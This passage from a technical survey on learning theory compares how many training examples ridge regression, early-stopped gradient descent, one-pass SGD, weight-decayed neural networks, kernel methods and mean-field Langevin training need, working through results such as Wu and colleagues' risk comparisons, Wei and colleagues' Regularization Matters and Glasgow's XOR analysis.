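In the example with 100 inputs and 100 examples, the gap is smaller still. Their risk formula gives gradient descent an excess risk of about 0.625 at the best stopping time, against 0.618 for ridge. Gradient descent would need two or three more examples to match ridge. Ridge saved 162 examples over converged least squares, and early stopping saves nearly as many.

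The example is also close to the best case for ridge. If the coefficients are independent normal variables with equal variance and the noise is normal, tuned ridge has the lowest average error of any method. Real signals are often stronger in some directions than in others.

### When the signal lies in the strong directions

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, drop the assumption that the signal is spread evenly. They compare the methods "instance-wise", on each problem separately instead of on the worst problem in a family. For every linear problem in their class, every sample size n and every λ ≥ 0, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk at most a constant times ridge's. The reverse is false, because on some problems the ratio of ridge's risk to gradient descent's grows as a power of n even with the best λ.

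The proof compares an upper bound on the risk of gradient descent with a lower bound on the risk of ridge, so the result does not come from a loose analysis of ridge. But the constant is unspecified. It depends on the distribution of the inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio, and it may exceed 1.69. If the risk falls as 1/n, a method with twice the risk needs twice as many examples to match the other. The theorem therefore does not rule out ridge needing fewer examples by a constant factor, and in the example above ridge needs 2% or 3% fewer.

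The last row of the table above shows why gradient descent has the advantage. In a direction with variance v well above λ, ridge loses a share of about λ/v of the coefficient. Reducing that loss requires a lower λ, which lets in noise from the weak directions. Gradient descent loses a share of only e^(−tv), which is negligible, so it can learn the strong directions almost fully while barely fitting the weak ones.

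How much this matters depends on the problem. Wu and colleagues calculate it for a standard family of problems with two parameters, a > 1 and r ≥ 0. The i-th strongest direction has variance vᵢ of at most about i^(−a). The parameter r measures how concentrated the signal is in the strong directions, and the family requires Σ vᵢ^(1−2r) wᵢ² to be bounded, where wᵢ is the coefficient of w* along direction i.

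A rough calculation gives the rates when vᵢ = i^(−a). About λ^(−1/a) directions have variance above λ, and noise in each costs about 1/n. Ridge also has a squared bias of order λ² from the strong directions, however concentrated the signal is. Its risk is therefore at least of order

λ² + λ^(−1/a)/n,

and the best λ brings this down to n^(−2a/(1+2a)) and no further. For gradient descent, the bias comes mainly from directions near or below the threshold 1/t, and it is of order t^(−2r). Balancing this against the same noise term gives n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)), which is the minimax rate. Ridge reaches that rate when r ≤ 1 but gets no benefit from any further concentration of the signal, a limit that theorists call saturation.

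The table also includes one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one step per example and never uses an example twice.

| Method | Reaches the minimax rate when | Worst-case rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, best λ | r ≤ 1 | no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)) |
| One-pass SGD | r ≥ (a − 1)/(2a), up to logarithms | no faster than about n^(−2r) |
| Gradient descent, best stopping time | always | none |

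For example, if a = 2 and r = 3, the risk falls as n^(−0.92) for gradient descent and as n^(−0.8) for ridge. Ignoring constants, reaching an excess risk of 0.001 takes about 1,800 examples with gradient descent and 5,600 with ridge. Although this difference is considerable, ridge's risk still falls faster than n^(−2/3) whenever r is at least 1, because a exceeds 1. That range includes every case in this family where ridge is slower than gradient descent.

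These results assume that the average label is an exactly linear function of the inputs, that the inputs are linear combinations of independent variables with light tails, and that the signal isn't too large relative to the noise. They also require a technical symmetry condition. Most importantly, the theorem guarantees that a good stopping time exists but doesn't give a way to find it, so gradient descent needs tuning as much as ridge does.

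The conclusion also covers only squared penalties and linear regression. Gradient descent on w is rotation-invariant, so an L1 penalty still needs fewer examples when only a few inputs matter. Wu and colleagues do not settle the comparison for logistic regression, and gradient descent has no such guarantee for convex problems in general.

### Using each example only once

SGD is closer than full gradient descent to how people train large models. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines how many examples SGD needs to match ridge's risk up to a constant factor. Its version of SGD takes one pass through the data with a constant step size and averages the weight vectors from the second half of the steps.

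With normal inputs, they proved, it is enough to multiply ridge's sample size by

(1 + R²) · κ · log(κR√n),

where n is ridge's sample size and R² is the ratio of signal to noise. The number κ measures how unevenly the variance is spread. It is the total variance of the inputs divided by n times the n-th largest variance among the directions (or the smallest, if there are fewer than n). When R² and κ are moderate, SGD needs only logarithmically more examples than ridge. For instance, if the i-th variance is 1/i^α with α ≤ 1, R² is constant and d is at most proportional to n, a factor of log² n is enough. That is less reassuring than it sounds, since log² n is already 48 at n = 1,000. But it is an upper bound, and if the signal is equally likely to point in any direction, they show that SGD needs no extra examples at all.

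They also found problems on which ridge needs almost quadratically more examples than SGD. In one, all the signal is in the strongest direction, and the remaining directions form a long, flat tail of weak ones. Ridge's bias is of order λ² and its noise term is of order 1/(nλ²), so no choice of λ makes their sum fall faster than 1/√n. SGD almost eliminates the bias with a small step size, and its risk falls as log² n/n. Their theorem implies that, up to a constant factor, ridge with as many as about 1.2 million examples does no better than SGD with 10,000.

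They also ran simulations with 200 inputs, tuning both methods and measuring the sample sizes at which the two methods reached the same risk. When all the true coefficients were equal, which was the hardest case for SGD, SGD needed a roughly constant multiple of ridge's sample size. When the coefficients fell off as i^(−10), so that nearly all the signal was in the strongest direction, SGD needed far fewer examples than ridge.

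The near-dominance of SGD depends on κ being moderate. Zou and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, one with variance 1 and one with a much smaller variance, say 1/10,000, where only the second affects the label. Least squares (ridge with λ = 0) does well with 100 examples. SGD needs on the order of 10,000 because the second input's gradient is so small and the first input limits the step size.

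Wu and colleagues later showed that neither method dominates across all well-specified linear problems. One-pass SGD can't train for longer without more data, so it does badly when much of the signal is in weak directions. In the power-law family with a = 2 and r = 0.1, SGD needs on the order of 100,000 examples to reach an excess risk of 0.1, while ridge needs on the order of 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Full gradient descent avoids this problem by reusing the data.

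### Small eigenvalues as a hidden penalty

Full gradient descent beats SGD when the variances fall quickly and smoothly, as in a power law with a > 1. It can do worse than SGD when there is a long tail of weak directions, because the tail acts as a penalty that no stopping time can remove.

Suppose one input has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1, while a million irrelevant inputs have variance 0.0001 each. There are 100 examples, and their labels have noise of variance 1. With so many inputs, least squares can fit every noisy label exactly.

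Ridge regression can be computed from the n × n matrix XXᵀ + nλI. The entries of XXᵀ compare pairs of examples. Any two examples are almost uncorrelated in their weak inputs, while each example's own weak inputs have squares that add up to about 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. The weak inputs therefore add approximately 100 times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, which has the same effect as raising λ by 100/100 = 1. In general, the effective regularisation is

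λ + (total variance of the weak directions)/n.

Even with λ = 0, the strong input's coefficient is multiplied by about 1/(1 + 1), or one half. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 on the strong input alone would shrink the coefficient by the same factor.

The exact fit itself does little harm, which theorists call benign overfitting. The model fits the noise in the training labels with a million tiny coefficients, whose contributions nearly cancel on a new input. In this example, noise adds only about 0.003 to the excess risk. Most of the excess risk, about 0.25, comes from shrinking the useful coefficient by half.

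A positive λ would only increase the shrinkage, so the best non-negative λ is zero, but a negative λ does better. With λ = −0.9, the effective regularisation is 0.1, the strong coefficient keeps 91% of its value, and the excess risk falls to about 0.03. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020) show in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* that a negative λ can help when the variances drop sharply and then level off, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Hastie and colleagues found a similar case in which many inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. In their model, the best λ tends to zero when there are far more inputs than examples.

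These results are consistent with the example with 100 inputs of equal variance. Hastie and colleagues show that the best λ is positive in the large-dimension limit when the signal has no special relation to the strong directions. The need for an explicit penalty therefore depends on which directions contain the signal and on how much shrinkage the other inputs already provide.

For gradient descent, the effective regularisation is 1/t plus the same contribution from the weak directions. Training for longer reduces only the first term. Wu and colleagues use this to construct a sequence of problems, one for each n, on which gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, while one-pass SGD has an excess risk of at most order (log n)/n. This holds even when the labels have no noise. Gradient descent reuses the same examples and gradually fits their labels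 through the weak inputs, which leaves little error to correct the strong coefficient. SGD uses a new example at each step, and the weights it has fitted to the weak inputs of earlier examples contribute almost nothing to predicting the new label. However, the advantage may appear only with an enormous sample, because SGD's progress on the strong direction depends on n^0.1, which is only 2.5 at n = 10,000.

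The proof that gradient descent can match ridge applies only when λ ≥ 0 and the step sizes are small enough that the weights don't oscillate. In the example with a million weak inputs, ridge with λ = −0.9 beats gradient descent no matter when training stops, because gradient descent recovers at most about half of the strong coefficient. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent can also match ridge with negative penalties if its steps are large enough for the weights to overshoot while the training loss still falls.

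## Does weight decay let a neural network learn from fewer examples than its kernel?

Ridge regression and the lasso choose coefficients for fixed inputs, whereas a neural network also learns features, the intermediate quantities from which its last layer computes a prediction. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) constructs a problem with d inputs on which a network trained with weight decay needs on the order of d examples, while the corresponding kernel method needs on the order of d². The theorem compares a penalised network with a kernel method, so despite the paper's title, the saving could come from learning features rather than from the penalty.

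### The neural tangent kernel

The network in the theorem has one hidden layer of m units. Unit j has a vector of input weights uⱼ and an output weight wⱼ, and the network computes

f(x) = Σ wⱼ [uⱼ·x]₊,

where [a]₊ equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise. This function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Write Θ for all the weights together.

If training moves the weights only slightly, from Θ₀ to Θ₀ + Δ, then

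f(x; Θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; Θ₀) + ∇f(x; Θ₀)·Δ,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in Δ, so training amounts to linear regression on the features ∇f(x; Θ₀). These depend on the random initial weights and not on the training data.

Very wide networks behave this way under a standard scaling of the weights. Small changes to many weights add up, so in a network with m units, each weight only has to shift by about 1/√m to change the output by 1. With 10,000 units, that is about 1% of a typical initial weight.

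The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the average of ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) over the random initial weights. It measures how similar two inputs look to the untrained network. For the ReLU network it has an explicit formula, which depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle θ between them. One of its components, for example, is x·x′ (1 − θ/π). A kernel predictor has the form

Σ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where the sum runs over the training examples and training chooses the coefficients βᵢ. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds a predictor of this form if the network is wide enough and starts from suitable random weights. Weight decay breaks the equivalence, because it keeps pulling the weights towards zero and they don't stay near their initial values.

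### A problem with two useful inputs

In Wei and colleagues' problem, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If it is +1, the first input is +1 or −1 at random and the second is 0. If it is −1, the first input is 0 and the second is +1 or −1 at random. The other d − 2 inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and carry no information about the label.

The label equals x₁² − x₂², and a linear score w·x can't predict it. An input and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, but their scores have opposite signs, so the score is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

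The penalised network minimises the logistic loss plus weight decay:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + λ‖Θ‖².

The theorem has two halves:

- **Kernel:** if n is at most a small constant times d², then with high probability every kernel predictor has an error rate above some positive constant that does not depend on d.
- **Network:** if the network has at least four hidden units and λ is smaller than a certain inverse power of n, the global minimiser of the penalised loss has an error rate of at most order √(d/n).

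For a small enough fixed target error, the network needs on the order of d examples and the kernel on the order of d², where d is the number of inputs. If d is 1,000, the network needs thousands of examples and the kernel needs millions, ignoring constants. Wei and colleagues prove the same gap for regression, with the squared error capped at 1.

Proving that the network with weight decay needs fewer samples than the kernel method requires an upper bound for the network and a lower bound for the kernel method, and this result gives both. The lower bound holds for every choice of β, so adding a ridge penalty, stopping early or using a different loss can't bring the number of samples the kernel method needs below it.

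Both methods are far from the best possible learner. In every example exactly one input is zero, and its position determines the label. A learner that knew this would need only one example. If that example is positive and its second input is zero, every new example whose second input is zero is positive and all others are negative. The theorem is about general-purpose methods that don't have this information.

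### Why the penalised network needs about d examples

The proof depends on the normalised margin. Doubling every weight in the network multiplies its output by four, since each term contains a product of two weights. Larger weights alone can therefore make the network's predictions look more confident. The normalised margin γ removes this effect. It is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ) over the training examples after all the weights are divided by ‖Θ‖, and it is positive when the network classifies every training example correctly.

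**A very small penalty selects the largest margin.** Let ρ be the norm of the global minimiser and γ its normalised margin. Take the network with the largest possible normalised margin, γ*, and rescale it to have norm ρ as well. The two networks pay the same penalty, so the minimiser's logistic loss can't be the higher one. The rescaled network classifies every example with a score of at least ρ²γ*, so its loss is at most exp(−ρ²γ*). The minimiser's least confident example alone contributes about exp(−ρ²γ)/n to its loss. Therefore

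exp(−ρ²γ)/n ≤ exp(−ρ²γ*), or γ ≥ γ* − (log n)/ρ².

As λ tends to zero, ρ grows without limit and γ approaches γ*.

The size of the objective gives another way to see this. It is roughly exp(−ρ²γ) + λρ², and the best ρ brings it down to

(λ/γ)(1 + log(γ/λ)).

The objective is nearly proportional to 1/γ. With λ = 10⁻⁶, halving the margin from 1/8 to 1/16 raises it from about 0.00010 to 0.00019. The argument uses only the scaling property, and Wei and colleagues prove the result for ReLU networks of any depth. They also show that a λ polynomially small in n is enough for the minimiser's margin to be at least a tenth of the largest possible. A network whose objective is within a factor of two of the minimum has a margin of at least a twentieth of the largest possible.

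**Four units achieve a margin of 1/8.** The network

[x₁]₊ + [−x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ = |x₁| − |x₂|

outputs exactly +1 or −1, always with the correct sign. It has eight non-zero weights, each of size 1, so ‖Θ‖² = 8. Normalising divides the output by 8, which leaves a margin of 1/8 whatever d is. A wider network can contain these four units and set its other weights to zero, so the largest possible margin is at least 1/8 at any width above four.

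Each input vector has length √(d − 1), because one of its first two coordinates is ±1, the other is 0, and each of the remaining d − 2 is ±1.

**A large margin relative to the input length implies a low test error.** Suppose someone replaced the labels with coin flips. Networks of norm 1 could match them only weakly, with an average agreement of at most order √(d/n). The reason is that if n vectors of length √(d − 1) get random signs, their average has a length of about √((d − 1)/n), and a network of norm 1 can't amplify it. A margin far above this level is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sample. The standard margin bound makes this precise: up to a constant factor and smaller terms, the error rate is at most the input length divided by γ√(2n). With γ = 1/8, that is

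8 √((d − 1)/(2n)),

which is of order √(d/n). Even if the omitted constant were 1, the bound would fall below 10% only when n exceeds about 3,200d, so the theorem describes growth with d better than it describes any practical sample size.

### Why the kernel needs about d²

The kernel compares a new input x with a training example xᵢ mainly through their inner product. The d − 2 noise bits contribute a sum of random signs, s, which is typically about √d in size. The first two coordinates add nothing to s if x and xᵢ have different labels. If the labels are the same, they add 1 or −1, depending on whether their signs there match.

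When the inner product is small compared with d, the kernel is approximately a constant, plus a multiple of the inner product, plus a multiple of its square divided by d. The linear term is useless for this problem. The squared term, averaged over the two possible signs of the useful input, is

- s²/d if the labels differ
- ((s + 1)² + (s − 1)²)/(2d) = (s² + 1)/d if they agree.

The only evidence about the label is thus the extra 1/d. The noise term, s²/d, averages about 1 and fluctuates by about as much. If we add up the contributions of n training examples, each counted toward its own label, the evidence totals about n/d and the noise about √n. (This ignores the linear term, which a good choice of coefficients can cancel.) The evidence exceeds the noise only when n exceeds d², or about 10,000 examples when d = 100.

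The theorem must also hold for better-chosen coefficients. Wei and colleagues first show that, after this averaging, the useful inputs can change the predictor by at most order Σ|βᵢ|/d. They then bound the noise from below. Squaring s produces about d²/2 products of pairs of noise bits. Each training example has its own combination of these products, and with fewer than a small constant times d² examples, no choice of coefficients makes the combinations cancel. The typical size of the noise is then at least of order √(Σβᵢ²), which is never less than Σ|βᵢ|/√n. If √n is well below d, the noise is larger than the useful part. The predictor is then biased in the same direction on positive and negative patterns, so it must misclassify at least one of the four.

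This argument guarantees only that the kernel's error is at least about 7 in a million. The theorem, with its proven constants, therefore doesn't establish that the kernel needs order d² examples to reach an error of, say, 10%. The kernel's true error when n is far below d² is presumably much higher than the guaranteed minimum, since the kernel has learned almost nothing about the label.

The two methods differ in much the same way as L1 and L2 penalties. A unit's contribution to the output depends on the direction of uⱼ and on the product |wⱼ|‖uⱼ‖. As in the two-layer diagonal network, weight decay on the two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product, so the solution can concentrate on four units. A kernel method corresponds to a squared penalty on the coefficients of infinitely many random units, so it spreads its coefficients over all of them. Wei and colleagues use a known result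 to show that, once the network has more than n hidden units, maximising its margin is equivalent to maximising the margin under an L1 constraint on all possible units.

This L1 penalty doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because the units can point in any direction. Weight decay on a ReLU network is therefore still rotation-invariant, so Ng's lower bound of order d examples still applies.

### Penalised and unpenalised networks in simulation

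Wei and colleagues also trained the same network with weight decay (λ = 0.0005) and without it (λ = 0), starting both runs from the same weights. Each example had 20 inputs, and a randomly chosen network with 10 hidden units supplied the labels. Both runs used 200 training examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 steps. Over 20 trials, the network trained with weight decay had higher average test accuracy and a larger average normalised margin.

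This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, which the theorem does not, but the result depends on the initial weights. These were all drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, which is large for this purpose. Without the penalty, the training error reached zero within 50 steps, and few hidden units changed which examples they responded to. Wei and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised network behaved like a kernel method.

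At each step, weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.9999, before adding the gradient of the loss. Over 20,000 steps, this alone would shrink a weight to 14% of its initial value. The penalty therefore seems to have left the network freer to learn features by shrinking its large random initial weights. Starting with small weights might have had the same effect, as it does in diagonal linear networks. The simulation used a single sample size and a different data distribution from the theorem's, so it doesn't measure how many examples the penalty saves.

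Another of their experiments varied the number of examples, n, and compared a network with a kernel method based on random ReLU features. The data again had 20 inputs, with labels from a random network of 6 hidden units. The trained network had n hidden units. Averaged over 100 trials, it had clearly lower test error than the kernel method as n grew, in both classification and regression. But λ was only 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 0.1, 20,000 steps of such weak decay would shrink a weight by 0.004%. The penalty therefore probably contributed little, and the advantage seems to come from feature learning that gradient descent achieved almost by itself.

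### Did the penalty cause the saving?

To attribute the saving to the penalty, one would have to show that the same network needs more examples without it.

The theorem comes close to showing this for one kind of unpenalised training. A very wide network that starts from large random weights and minimises the squared loss by gradient descent ends up close to a kernel predictor, so the lower bound of order d² applies to it as far as the approximation holds. The penalised global minimiser therefore needs fewer samples than this kind of training, by a factor of order d. This comparison does not show whether the penalised minimiser also needs fewer samples than unpenalised training from small weights.

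Setting λ = 0 in the objective doesn't answer the question either. Once some network classifies every training example correctly, the unpenalised logistic loss has no minimiser, because scaling up that network's weights always lowers the loss further. So networks with tiny margins can reach a loss as close to zero as those with large ones. Which of these networks training approaches depends on the algorithm, and the algorithm may produce large margins even without a penalty.

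The small penalty in Wei and colleagues' theorem makes this possibility more plausible. In the ridge example with 100 inputs, the best penalty was strong and reduced the error by shrinking noisy coefficients. In the theorem, λ is close to zero, and the penalty only determines which of the networks that already fit the data is selected. If gradient descent alone selects a similar network, the penalty is redundant. Researchers had proved results of this kind for logistic regression and some other models, but Wei and colleagues described the case of two-layer ReLU networks as open. According to a NeurIPS reviewer of *Regularization Matters* (2019), they also remarked that their results might hold even when the only regularisation comes from the optimiser.

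### Reaching the global minimum

The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. This loss is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent could get stuck elsewhere. The usual proofs that gradient descent finds a global minimum rely on large initial weights and no penalty, the conditions that make a network behave like a kernel method.

Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss in an infinitely wide network. The time needed to get within ε of that minimum grows as d²/ε⁴, up to factors that depend on the sample size and other properties of the problem. The algorithm continually replaces a small fraction of the units with random new ones. If some direction would lower the objective, a few units already point that way, and their weights grow exponentially until they lower it noticeably.

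Two gaps remain between this result and the sample-size theorem. The convergence proof requires a differentiable activation function, but the ReLU isn't differentiable at zero, as another reviewer of *Regularization Matters* pointed out. The fraction of units that the algorithm replaces is also exponentially small in d, which is meaningful for an infinite network, but in an ordinary network the algorithm would rarely replace even one unit.

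Later work suggests that a penalty can make optimisation easier. In *The role of explicit regularization in overparameterized neural networks*, Liang (2021) proved that when two-layer ReLU networks of only moderate width are trained with a suitable explicit penalty, every local minimum has a small test error, so training doesn't have to find the global one. He also gave polynomial-time algorithms that find suitable solutions for convolutional networks and, under an additional assumption on the data, for fully connected ones. If unpenalised training gets stuck at poor local minima, a penalty could reduce the number of examples needed in practice by helping the optimiser avoid them.

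Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent with weight decay comes close to a global minimum of the training loss, excluding the penalty, for a broad class of smooth networks with the squared loss. The result requires several conditions on the network, the starting point and the learning rate. They add weight decay because gradient descent on the training loss alone has no such guarantee in general. They also give a sufficient condition for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. The condition is roughly that the network stays near the low-loss region long enough for its predictions to become less variable.

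However, Wei and colleagues' bound requires a large margin as well as a fit to the training data. On their problem, a kernel predictor can also fit the training data and still have a high test error. Wang and colleagues don't compare the number of examples needed with and without weight decay.

### Noise as a penalty

Mean-field Langevin dynamics introduces a penalty by adding noise to gradient descent. It treats a wide network as a probability distribution over hidden units and updates the weights θⱼ of each unit by

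θⱼ ← θⱼ − η gⱼ + √(2λη) ξⱼ,

where η is the step size, gⱼ is a suitably scaled gradient of the training loss plus weight decay, and ξⱼ is a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient moves the units towards useful positions, while the noise spreads them out. With many units and small steps, the long-run distribution of units minimises

training loss + λ × relative entropy.

The relative entropy measures how far the distribution of units is from a normal distribution centred at zero. It combines a squared-norm penalty with a penalty on concentrating the units, so λ controls both. Because the network's output is an average over units, a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution of units. The objective then has a single minimum, and the noise helps training reach it.

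*Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used this method to learn sparse parities. Each of the d inputs has the same magnitude and a random sign, and the label is the sign of the product of k of them. The learner must identify those k inputs from the data. For k = 2 this is exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. Wei and colleagues' problem is a version of the k = 2 case, because rotating their first two inputs by 45 degrees turns the four patterns into (±0.71, ±0.71), with a positive label when the signs agree.

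They proved that the error rate is at most of order k² (log k)² d/n, up to slowly growing factors. Kernel methods need on the order of d^k examples. With d = 100 and k = 4, that is 100 million examples, while the bound for the noisy network falls below 10% at about 31,000, ignoring constants. For fixed k, the bound falls as d/n, faster than Wei and colleagues' √(d/n).

In the proof, the penalty keeps the trained network in the class of networks with relative entropy at most M, which can fit random labels only to order √(M/n). Each input coordinate has magnitude 1/√d, so a unit needs weights of order √d to respond to the k relevant coordinates. Moving units that far from zero gives a relative entropy of order d for fixed k, and Suzuki and colleagues show that some network with this relative entropy classifies every input correctly with a fixed margin. A more careful version of the argument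 gives the rate d/n.

Learning may not require the penalty, even though the proof uses it. Suzuki and colleagues compare their result with Telgarsky's from 2023, in which gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with small steps, achieves the same d/n rate on exclusive-or without the noise. Suzuki and colleagues add a bound on the number of training steps and a guarantee for parities with k above 2. But the required width and number of steps are exponential in d, and e^d is already more than 10⁴³ for d = 100.

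Their experiment used far smaller networks. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden units for 10,000 steps on exclusive-or, with up to 150 inputs and 2,000 examples. The sample size at which test accuracy first rose above 50% grew almost linearly with d, while nearly perfect accuracy required on the order of d² examples. One would expect the linear growth from feature learning. But they had no matching run without noise and weight decay, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the penalty contributed.

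*Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2025) extended the approach to problems in which the label is any suitable function of a few unknown projections of the input, plus noise. Training uses a squared-norm penalty and an entropy penalty that comes from noise added to the gradient updates. The number of examples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the input dimension d when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. Earlier analyses of gradient training without this added noise often required a number of examples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent that depends on the function.

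This reduction in examples requires more computation, which may grow exponentially with the effective dimension. As Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out, k projections of d inputs involve only kd unknown numbers, and researchers already knew of slow algorithms that need about d examples when k is fixed. The gap between d and the higher powers of d therefore reflects the limits of fast algorithms. A method that uses exponentially more computation can close the gap with or without a penalty.

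*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the penalty isn't the source of the saving. The setting is regression with normally distributed inputs, where the target is the network's own activation function applied to one hidden projection of the input, or a combination of M such terms. Each unit's input weights are fixed at length 1, so only their direction matters. With a small λ, the squared error is of order d/n for one hidden direction and Md/n for M of them, up to logarithmic factors. Methods that keep the random initial features have an error of at least order d^p/n when the labels are noisy, where p depends on the activation function and can be well above 1.

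The trained network achieves the lower error because its units concentrate around the hidden directions. This concentration comes from the data, despite the entropy penalty, which is smallest when the units point evenly in all directions. It appears only when the penalty is weak (small λ) and disappears when λ reaches order 1.

Shang and colleagues do find that the penalty resembles ridge regression in one way. Once the features have settled, the output weights solve a penalised least-squares problem whose penalty behaves like a squared norm. This could reduce the noise in the final fit, but they don't prove that it does. The method also has to start with a suitable activation function. They give examples where the activation doesn't match the target and the network fails to adapt to the hidden direction.

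## Can a network trained without a penalty learn from as few examples?

A network trained without a penalty can learn from as few examples on nearly the same problem that Wei and colleagues used to compare weight decay with the kernel. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that stochastic gradient descent with no penalty and no added noise learns from about d examples, up to powers of log d, while the kernel needs about d². A saving of this order therefore doesn't require a penalty. But Glasgow's theorem requires new examples at every training step, and the guarantees for reusing a fixed training set are weaker.

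### The same problem, rotated by 45 degrees

In Glasgow's problem, each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two. The label is positive for the patterns (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and negative for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These are the four patterns of Wei and colleagues' problem, rotated by 45 degrees and multiplied by √2. The other d − 2 inputs are random signs in both problems.

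The rotation doesn't affect learning, because both the network and the training algorithm are rotation-invariant. The only real difference is that Glasgow's two useful inputs are stronger by a factor of √2. That should change the constants but not the growth with d, although the theorem doesn't formally cover the weaker signal.

The network averages p units, each of which computes aⱼ[wⱼ·x]₊, and training adjusts both layers to reduce the logistic loss. Each wⱼ starts in a random direction with a small length θ = 1/(log d)^C, where C is a constant, and each aⱼ starts at θ or −θ. Every step uses a new batch of at least d/θ examples and a step size η of at most θ. Within C log d/η steps, the population loss falls to a level that tends to zero as d grows. With the smallest batch and the largest step size, the total number of examples is

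C · d · (log d)^(2C+1).

The proof doesn't give a value for C, and that value matters at realistic sizes. If C were 2, the formula would give about 31 million examples for d = 1,000, which is more than d². The theorem shows that the network eventually needs fewer examples than the kernel as d grows, but not how large d must be.

### How training finds the two inputs

While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero on every example. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is then about −y, regardless of the other units' weights, so each unit evolves almost independently.

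Each example can be paired with its mirror image, which has the same label and noise inputs but opposite signs on the two useful inputs. The noise inputs usually determine whether a unit is active, so it is active on both examples or on neither, and the two examples' effects on its weights for the useful inputs cancel. When the useful inputs are strong enough to determine whether the unit is active, it is active only on the example that these weights already point towards, so the effects don't cancel. If the unit's output weight is positive, the gradient step then moves these weights further towards that example's pattern when the label is positive, and away from it when the label is negative.

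The share of pairs that fail to cancel is proportional to how closely the unit already aligns with the pattern, so the alignment grows exponentially. Each step multiplies the component along the positive patterns by about 1 + 0.4η and the component along the negative patterns by about 1 − 0.4η. For a unit with a negative output weight, these two factors are swapped. At the start, only about 1/√d of a unit's length lies along the useful direction. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, this component takes about 120 steps to grow a hundredfold and become comparable in size to the noise.

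The loss barely changes during this phase. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in several kinds of network trained on parities of two to four bits among up to 30. The error usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, while other measurements showed steady progress throughout.

The weak initial signal also explains the batch size. The useful part of the gradient starts at a relative size of about 1/√d, and the random error in an average over m examples is about 1/√m. The signal exceeds this error only if m is larger than d.

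In the second phase, the output is no longer small and the units affect one another. A unit aligned with a pattern is active on almost every example with that pattern and almost none with the opposite one. Its input and output weights speed up each other's growth, so it outgrows the units that are still mostly noise. Growth is fastest for the pattern on which the network is least confident, which keeps the four patterns balanced. Glasgow notes that this part of the proof depends on training both layers together. With fixed output weights, the aligned units would grow only linearly, and the noisy units might grow as fast.

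### What the theorem leaves open

Glasgow's algorithm uses each example once, so it has no fixed training set to overfit. Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns a network trained on one fixed sample, which it could overfit, so a penalty matters more there. The usual way to extend Glasgow's result to a fixed sample is to show that the gradient on the sample is close to its expected value for all possible weights at once. Glasgow notes that this requires on the order of d² examples, as many as the kernel needs, so extending the result would take a different method.

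*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a simpler problem, in which a ReLU network with two hidden units learns a linear target. Gradient descent on both layers, reusing the same data at every step, succeeds with a number of examples proportional to d. But ordinary least squares can also learn a linear target from about d examples.

Another gap is accuracy. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, observe that Glasgow's theorem guarantees a loss of ε only when the number of inputs, d, is at least exp((1/ε)^C) for some constant C. For ε = 0.1, d must be at least 22,000 if C = 1 and more than 10⁴³ if C = 2.

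The guarantee is weaker still for normally distributed inputs, many of which lie close to the boundary between the labels. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, extended the analysis to this case and showed that about d examples are again enough, up to powers of log d. Their bound on the loss is of order 1/√(log log d), which, ignoring the constant, is still 0.62 when d is a million. They also showed that the network almost always classifies a new example correctly if it is not too close to the boundary.

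Needing about d examples is close to optimal only among rotation-invariant methods. A learner that knew the label was the XOR of two inputs could check every pair against the data. With 10,000 inputs there are about 50 million pairs, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so about 30 examples would usually be enough.

### Large margins without a penalty

Before Glasgow's proof, most researchers approached the question through margins. The bound that Wei and colleagues used for their penalised network applies to any network with a large normalised margin, however it was trained. If gradient descent without a penalty also produces a large margin, the same number of examples is enough.

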